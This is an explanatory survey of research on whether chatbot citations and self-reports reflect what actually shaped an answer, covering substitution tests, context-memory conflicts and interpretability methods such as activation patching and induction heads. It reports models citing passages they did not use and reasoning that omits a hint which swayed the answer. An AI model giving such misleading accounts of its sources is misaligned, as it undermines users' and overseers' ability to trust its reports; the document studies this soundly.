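Chatbots that retrieve text usually cite it, and a reader may assume that the answer came from the cited text. Wallat and colleagues argued in 2025 that a cited passage can support an answer that did not come from it. In their terms, as set out in *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), a citation is *correct* if the passage implies the claim, and *faithful* if the passage also had a causal influence on the claim. A model that learned Curie's birthplace in training can write "Warsaw" and then cite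 whichever passage agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalisation*.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used better controls to repeat an earlier test for post-rationalization. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one for each sentence. The researchers copy four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for it, then run the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

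With Qwen2.5 7B, the citation moved to the planted passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web text. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, did about as badly. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to have made citations much more faithful.

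A control run was essential for one version of the test, in which the words went into a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but it did so every time without the planted words, so the high rate is not by itself evidence of post-rationalisation.

Planting shows what determines the citation, which isn't necessarily what determined the answer. The model might have taken "Heath Ledger" from the article about him and then attached the wrong citation number. Abbas and colleagues therefore took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If Curie's birth year is changed to 1893 in the passages and the model answers 1893, it used the passages, whereas if it still answers 1867, it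 relied on what it learned in training.

| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, share with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited a passage for nearly all the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. None of the citations for claims made from memory could support them, because the edit had removed the true value from every passage. A standard automatic check, in which a second model judges whether a passage implies the claim, did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

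The share of claims that came from memory depended on how far the edit moved the date. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at more than a century. The model relies more on memory when the passage is less believable. An earlier version of the experiment left the true date in some passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates because dates copied from a title appeared to come from memory. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest Qwen model reported the false date, gave the true one and disputed the source.

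Passages that a model doesn't cite can also affect its output. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that a person would choose. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents, one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the set of citations. A change in the citations alone is weak evidence of influence, but the citations didn't identify everything in the input that affected the output.

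### When a document contradicts the model

The substitution test is one of many experiments that put retrieved text in conflict with training. How often models follow the text depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with a sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models gave that wrong answer. In the middle column, the model had already answered the question without the sentence. In the last column, which covers 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

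| Model | Sentence shown first | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The first column overstates how readily the sentence overrides correct answers learned in training. Without a document, Claude got 52% of the questions right and GPT-5.5 got 62%, so on many questions there was no correct answer to override.

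Models switched to the false answer less often when the subject was famous. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95.3% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia but only 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. GPT-5.5's rate dropped almost as much, from 94.6% to 71.0%. This fits the idea that frequent mentions in training make a memory stronger, but this part of the evidence is a correlation, because Jeripity Venkata intervened on the prompt and not on the training data. Page views are also only a rough guide to what a corpus contains.

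Telling a model to answer from memory doesn't always stop text in the prompt from changing its answer. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge. Its answer matched the belief it had shown earlier 89.2% of the time when a passage agreed with that belief, 71.8% when an implausible passage contradicted it, and 33.7% when a plausible one did. GPT-5.5 resisted far better in Jeripity Venkata's test, but the two studies differ in more than the model. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, and questions on which real sources disagree, so the model's beliefs may have been easier to change.

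Seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can also determine whether a model's answer follows the prompt or its training data. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that state a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then ask for that country's capital. On average, the models gave the true capital 30% of the time. Rewording the question alone changed this share by up to 95 percentage points in one model. For Pythia 2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In several newer models, the same paragraph lowered that share.

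Post-training also had an effect, but its direction varied between models. It made the Qwen3 models 10 points less likely to answer questions about capitals from memory, and the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models 41 points more likely. Such an experiment therefore measures how strongly a passage influences the answer relative to memory for one model and one wording, and the result may not hold for another.

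### Why the effects do not add up

When the retrieved article and the training documents conflict, you can at least tell from the answer which source the model followed. In ordinary use, both contain the answer "Warsaw", so the answer alone doesn't show which one led to it. The following table gives invented probabilities of that answer for four combinations of the two causes.

| | No retrieved passage | Retrieved passage |
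|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the Curie documents** | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| **Trained with the Curie documents** | 0.90 | 0.97 |

For the model trained with the documents, the passage raises the probability by 0.07. For the model trained without them, it raises it by 0.90. Both figures are correct causal effects of the same passage. The difference between them is called the *interaction*:

> (0.97 − 0.90) − (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.07 − 0.90 = −0.83

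The minus sign means that each cause has a smaller effect when the other is present. The training documents likewise raise the probability by 0.85 without the passage but by only 0.02 with it. The effects of each cause alone add up to 1.75, but the two causes together raise the probability by only 0.92. The passage's effect still depends on the training documents when measured in log-odds, at 5.9 without them and 1.3 with them.

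Shapley values would divide the 0.92 into 0.485 for the passage and 0.435 for the training documents. These shares sum to 0.92, but someone who wants to predict what happens if the search system fails needs the 0.07.

Only the bottom row of the table takes little compute to measure, because the model trained with the documents already exists and only has to be run on two prompts. The top row requires another pretraining run without the documents, and averaging out the effect of the random seed requires several runs for each row. Researchers therefore almost never measure the full table for a particular set of documents.

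Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues did fill in all four cells in their experiment with anonymised text, for the names in a whole corpus. The table arranges their LAMA scores for models with 1.7 billion parameters in the same way.

| | No passage | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on anonymised text** | 3.9% | 48.5% |
| **Trained on original text** | 34.7% | 43.2% |

The passage raised the first model's score by 44.6 points and the second's by 8.5, an interaction of about −36 points. The anonymised test questions also contribute to the difference between the rows, but the pattern is the same as in the invented table.

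Fine-tuning lets researchers compare a model before and after it trains on a passage, and it takes less compute than pretraining. Trinh and colleagues asked three models questions about computer security, with six passages in the input, and used four methods to score how much each passage influenced the answer. They then fine-tuned the models on a collection that included three of the six passages and repeated the scoring. The rankings changed considerably, with agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Scores from the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability, including ContextCite, mostly fell.

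Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows its content. However, the lower scores may well be right as estimates of a counterfactual, since the passage makes less difference to a model that has learned the same thing elsewhere, as in the bottom row of the table. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the passage is irrelevant, because the model may not have needed it.

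They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages had been in the fine-tuning data. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They call for methods that measure how much both the input and the weights contribute, which suggests that no established method yet ranks training documents and retrieved passages on one scale.

Abbas and colleagues had a similar result when they used removal to identify claims that models had made from memory. They measured the chance that a claim from memory gets a more suspicious score than a claim from the passages. ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5 7B, where random guessing would score 0.5. Deleting a passage takes away support for the right answer without offering another, and a model can fall back on memory or the remaining passages. Substituting a false value makes the model choose between that value and the right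 answer.

The best signal tested compares the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and it averaged 0.79 across the six models. But it mainly detects whether the value is in the model's memory, which doesn't establish that the model used that memory in its answer. Of 425 claims by Qwen2.5 7B, the model could produce the value without any passages for 220, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of those.

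Even the substitution test can't establish where an answer came from when the retrieved passage and the model's memory agree. If the model's answer changes from 1867 to 1893 when the date in the passage does, we learn that the model follows the passage when it conflicts with memory. When both sources give 1867, the model might have given that answer from either one alone, in which case each was a sufficient cause.

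### Asking the model what it used

A user might ask the chatbot whether it took "Warsaw" from the document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer such questions. The models nearly always reported using the document when it stated the answer, and using their own knowledge when the document was irrelevant.

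As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *cache* and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers let the model answer, edited the cache, and then asked about the source.

- Removing the document from the cache, or replacing it with a different one, never changed the report. The models therefore weren't rereading the document to see whether it supported the answer.
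- Copying the cached results for the question and answer from another run with the same words but a different document changed the report every time. A model with an irrelevant document in its input now reported having used the document.

The report thus depends on a trace left from answering and isn't just a plausible story made up afterwards. But the experiments don't establish that the report is accurate. When asked for the capital of France and given a document that states it, the models report using the document, even though they answer "Paris" just as readily without it. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the stored trace may record only that evidence was available, not that the model used it.

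In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained small classifiers to detect from a model's internal state whether it was recalling a name or copying it from a passage. These classifiers scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while classifiers given only the text scored at most 0.68. To get clear labels, the researchers used names that the model could recall but the passage lacked, or names that the passage gave but the model didn't seem able to recall. Because each training example had only one source, the high scores don't show what a label would mean when the passage and the model's memory both supply the name. A "memory" label also doesn't identify any training document.

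### Effects carried by the model's own words

A language model takes its own earlier tokens as input, so a passage can affect the end of an answer by influencing the beginning. Suppose a chatbot first writes "The article says she was born in the Polish capital" and then concludes "Warsaw". If a researcher deletes the article but leaves the first sentence, the chatbot will probably still conclude "Warsaw", and the article will seem to have had no effect.

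Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that many methods count only the direct influence of the prompt on each token. Their method, CAGE, also follows the indirect paths. It scales the influences on each token or sentence so that they add up to 1, then multiplies them along each path and adds up the paths. For example, let the direct influences on "Warsaw" be 0.2 from the article, 0.1 from the question and 0.7 from the chatbot's first sentence, and let the influences on that sentence be 0.9 from the article and 0.1 from the question (all invented). The article's total influence is

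> 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.83

and the question's is 0.17. Counting only direct influence would make the article seem twice as important as the question, when it is nearly five times as important.

CAGE improved measures of accuracy by up to 40% on average in tests with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But it sets negative influences to zero, so it ignores text that made the answer less likely, and it assumes that influence passes along a path proportionally. *Tokengeist* applies a similar idea to conversations with several turns, tracing an output back to an earlier message and then tracing that message back too. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each part of a written chain of reasoning affects the parts after it, and the number of model runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

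Researchers can also separate direct and indirect effects by experiment, using *causal mediation analysis*. Suppose adding "a professor thinks the answer is Paris" to the prompt changes both the model's written reasoning and its final answer. To measure the direct effect, a researcher adds the hint but makes the model continue from the reasoning it wrote without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher leaves out the hint but supplies the reasoning the model wrote with it. Neither step requires training. The two effects can interact, so they may not add up to the total effect.

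Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used this method and found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. For three small models, at least 80% of the answers that a hint had changed came with reasoning that didn't mention it. Earlier studies took such omissions as a sign that the reasoning was only a rationalization. But in many of Zaman and Srivastava's tests, replacing the reasoning with three dots while keeping the hint changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, and in up to 60%. Searching a model's reasoning for a mention of the prompt or a retrieved passage can therefore miss an influence that passes through that reasoning.

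Search agents write their own queries, so training can also influence an output by affecting which pages they retrieve. A model that learned in training that Curie was Polish may search for "Curie Warsaw birthplace" and retrieve a page that confirms it. Removing the page would then measure only part of training's contribution, because training also helped put the page in the input. Khan and Bhuyan avoided this problem by switching off the agents' searches and giving every model the same five passages.

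## What the model's internal computation reveals about its training

Brink and colleagues could often tell from a model's internal state whether it was recalling a name or copying it from a passage. Researchers can also change that state while the model runs to find out which parts of the network produce an answer such as "Warsaw". These experiments are causal and take seconds, whereas retraining takes weeks. But researchers run them on a model that is already trained, so connecting those parts to any training text takes further work.

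### Copying a value from one run into another

A language model processes text in layers. *Attention heads* in each layer carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and blocks of *neurons* then transform the information at each token. The numbers these components produce for a particular text are the model's *activations*.

*Activation patching* overwrites some of the activations in one run with values saved from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. For the Curie example, it would go like this:

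1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Marie Curie was born in" and "Albert Einstein was born in". The model completes the first with "Warsaw" and the second with "Ulm".
2. Run the model on the Curie prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Einstein prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a certain layer at the surname, with the value from the Curie run.
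4. Check how far the answer has moved from "Ulm" towards "Warsaw".
5. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

Suppose the model's score for "Warsaw" minus its score for "Ulm" is 4 in the Curie run and −4 in the Einstein run (all numbers are invented). If patching a value from the Curie run into the Einstein run raises the Einstein difference to 2, the copied value has produced (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75% of the full change. Nothing else differed between the patched and unpatched Einstein runs, so the copied value caused the shift.

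Copying a value from the Curie run into the Einstein run tests whether it is *sufficient* to produce "Warsaw". Copying from the Einstein run into the Curie run tests whether the value it replaces was *necessary*. The results can differ. If two heads can each supply "Warsaw" alone, either is sufficient in the Einstein run, but overwriting one in the Curie run doesn't change the output. If a later component needs input from both heads, each head's value is necessary but not sufficient alone.

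A null result is therefore easy to misread. The answer may stay the same even if the copied value carried half of what the model needed, but *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, says an unchanged answer means the relevant information was elsewhere. Some models also have backup heads that become active when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so the first head looked much less important than it was.

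Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here are questions about a birthplace, so the experiment would miss the components that detect that topic.

Patching holds the model's weights fixed and doesn't involve the pretraining corpus, which can affect the answer only through the weights. If two different corpora produced the same weights, every patching experiment would give the same result for both. Patching might show that a certain layer supplies "Warsaw" when the model reads "Curie", but it can't show whether the model learned the fact from one biography or from 40 web pages.

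A component can matter to an answer without holding anything specific to the fact in question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a model with 0.6 billion parameters as it answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so they probably supplied something that all the questions required. A researcher who mistook these neurons for the model's memory of Paris might search the corpus for pages about Paris, and would probably miss the text that shaped them.

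### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together perform a task. A network can have many circuits for the same task, so researchers can't always find a single circuit and then look for the data that produced it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of each as a set of logical steps.

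Preferring the simplest explanation of a model's computation does not always narrow the choice to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two equally small explanations, where a symmetry of the model turns each into the other.

Language models can also contain different circuits that perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a circuit that could do this with all the model's other connections switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Both circuits preferred the right name every time. They used 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and shared 96, while two random selections of the same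 sizes would share about 46.

Switching off the first circuit left 1,193 of the second's connections in place, but accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. This suggests the two circuits are not simply spare copies of each other. A circuit that can do a task alone may still rely on other parts of the full model when it runs inside it.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing connections one at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters, just as leave-one-out tests miss the influence of redundant documents.

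Different analysis settings can also lead to different circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran 15,840 combinations of settings on the small version of GPT-2 and the same task, using only settings from published software. Just under half of them produced a usable circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most frequent description placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most frequent placed it mainly in the late ones. Descriptions of circuits of the same size agreed more often than descriptions of random ones, so the results weren't arbitrary, but two careful analysts could still give contradictory accounts of one behaviour.

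Yavuz also found several sufficient mechanisms for factual answers, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question took two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz ran each model on the first step alone, then copied the values of 12 selected neurons into its run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France") to the final one. Copying random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the preference. This was more common when the model's preference for its original answer had been weaker, though Yavuz presents that pattern as exploratory.

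If several mechanisms can produce "Warsaw", the documents that appear responsible may depend on which mechanism a researcher traces. A complete account of the model would show how the mechanisms work together, but no one has produced one for a large model. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such an account has proved difficult to achieve. Anthropic's interpretability team has had more success in translating internal activity into text, although it does not yet consider these translations reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A translation might show that a representation of Poland was active when the model answered the question about Curie, but not which documents had connected her with Poland.

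### How induction heads form

Researchers have made more progress with the *induction head*, a simple mechanism that appears early in training. It is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A occurs again, the head makes B more likely. For example, if an article has already mentioned "Marie Skłodowska", an induction head makes "Skłodowska" more likely after the next "Marie" (treating each name as one token).

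The mechanism usually takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with information about the one before it, so the position of "Skłodowska" records that "Marie" came before it. The induction head can then search for a position with that mark. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, one layer isn't enough because "Skłodowska" and the second "Marie" initially share no information. Researchers identify induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice, so it cannot rely on memorised phrases.

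Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form abruptly, at the same time as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, a form of *in-context learning*. The timing is only a correlation. Switching off the heads in a finished small model makes its in-context learning much worse, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this shows only that the finished model depends on them, not that it acquired the ability because they formed.

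Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the network's design so the mechanism could form within one layer. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier. The researchers describe their evidence as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

The researchers in that experiment intervened on the network, whereas Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, changed the training data. They trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled how often an earlier token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. Reliability mattered more than frequency in determining whether induction heads formed. The heads never formed when the same token followed only 10% of the time, however often tokens recurred. They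 did form when recurrences made up just 10% of the text, as long as the same token followed at least 30% of the time.

The training recipe matters too. In runs on web text, Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training steps before induction heads appeared was roughly

> steps = *T* / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

where *B* is the number of text sequences in each batch, *C* is their length in tokens and *T* is a constant. Doubling the length means that the heads appear after about 35% fewer steps. Two developers could therefore train on the same corpus and see the same mechanism form at different times.

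### Finding the text that forms a head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used influence functions to estimate how each training sample affected a particular attention head, instead of how it affected an answer. They tested the estimates by retraining Pythia models. Removing the small fraction of samples with the highest scores for induction heads hindered the formation of these heads, and adding more such samples made them form sooner. Removing or adding random samples had no comparable effect, so the change in the amount of text doesn't explain the result.

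Many of the influential samples were repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX (a typesetting language) and XML (a format for labelled data). In XML, the tags that open and close a section share a name, and LaTeX has similar pairs of commands. A model can predict the second name by copying the first. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that reliable repetition helps induction heads form.

The experiment by Chen, Luo and Pan is good causal evidence, but it concerns groups of samples and a general copying mechanism. It does not show that the method could find the documents from which a model learned a single fact, which may depend on many components.

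The same changes to the data also altered the models' in-context learning. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as causal evidence that induction heads support the ability. Alternatively, repetitive text may also help models use earlier text in other ways, in which case the changes in induction heads and in-context learning would have a common cause.

A head's function can also change after it forms. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate. The paper reports that some heads start as induction heads and later become function-vector heads. The text that formed such a head may reveal little about what the head does in the finished model.

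### Co-occurrence and linear relations

For facts, the connection between a model's internals and its corpus is so far mostly a correlation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied why models represent some relations, such as that between a country and its capital, more simply than others. Let *s* be a model's activations for a subject and *o* its activations for the matching object. The model represents a relation *linearly* if the same table of numbers *W* and list of numbers *b* work for every subject:

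> *o* ≈ *W* *s* + *b*

Researchers can test this by using the formula to change the model's answer. To replace the object *o* with another object *o*′, they add *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*) to *s*, where *W*⁻¹ is an approximate inverse of *W*, and let the model continue. In an invented example with single numbers, *W* is 2 and *b* is 1. If the value for "Curie" is 3, the formula gives 7, the value for "Warsaw". If the value for "Paris" is 9, adding (9 − 7) / 2 = 1 to the value for "Curie" should make the model answer "Paris". The "causality" score measures how often such edits succeed.

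Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how often a relation's subjects and objects occurred together in the corpus and how linearly the model represented the relation. In OLMo 7B, linear representations consistently formed once a relation's subject-object pairs occurred together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J.

The term "causality" refers only to the edit inside the model. A successful edit shows that changing the subject's activations in this way changes the answer. The link to the corpus is a correlation, because the researchers didn't train models on text with altered counts. Fame could confound this correlation, as it can with word counts. Nearly every country also has one clear capital, which might make the relation between countries and capitals easier to represent linearly.

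### Influence on a concept

An ordinary influence score estimates how a document affects the loss on a particular answer, so it can favour documents that merely share the answer's wording. Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure a document's effect on a concept inside the model instead. Researchers often represent a concept as a direction *v* among the activations. They can find such directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into recurring patterns. If *h* stands for the model's activations on some text, *v* · *h* measures how strongly the concept is present. Putting this in place of the loss on the answer in the influence formula gives

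> influence on the concept = −∇(*v* · *h*) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

where *z* is a training document and the last two factors are the same as before. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training should strengthen the concept.

Using a direction for Poland, the method could find a French page about "Varsovie" that a search for the English answer would miss, but it could also find pages about Polish football that have nothing to do with Curie. It is better suited to general habits than to single facts. Kowal and colleagues tested it on emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on bad advice. It worked about as well as ordinary influence functions, as did simpler approximations that ran more than ten times faster.

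The scores also depend on whether the direction represents what its label suggests. Researchers often check a direction by using it as a steering vector, but Barez and colleagues warn that steering can alter several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. If the direction labelled "Poland" also responded to Nobel prizes, the ranking would mix documents about both.
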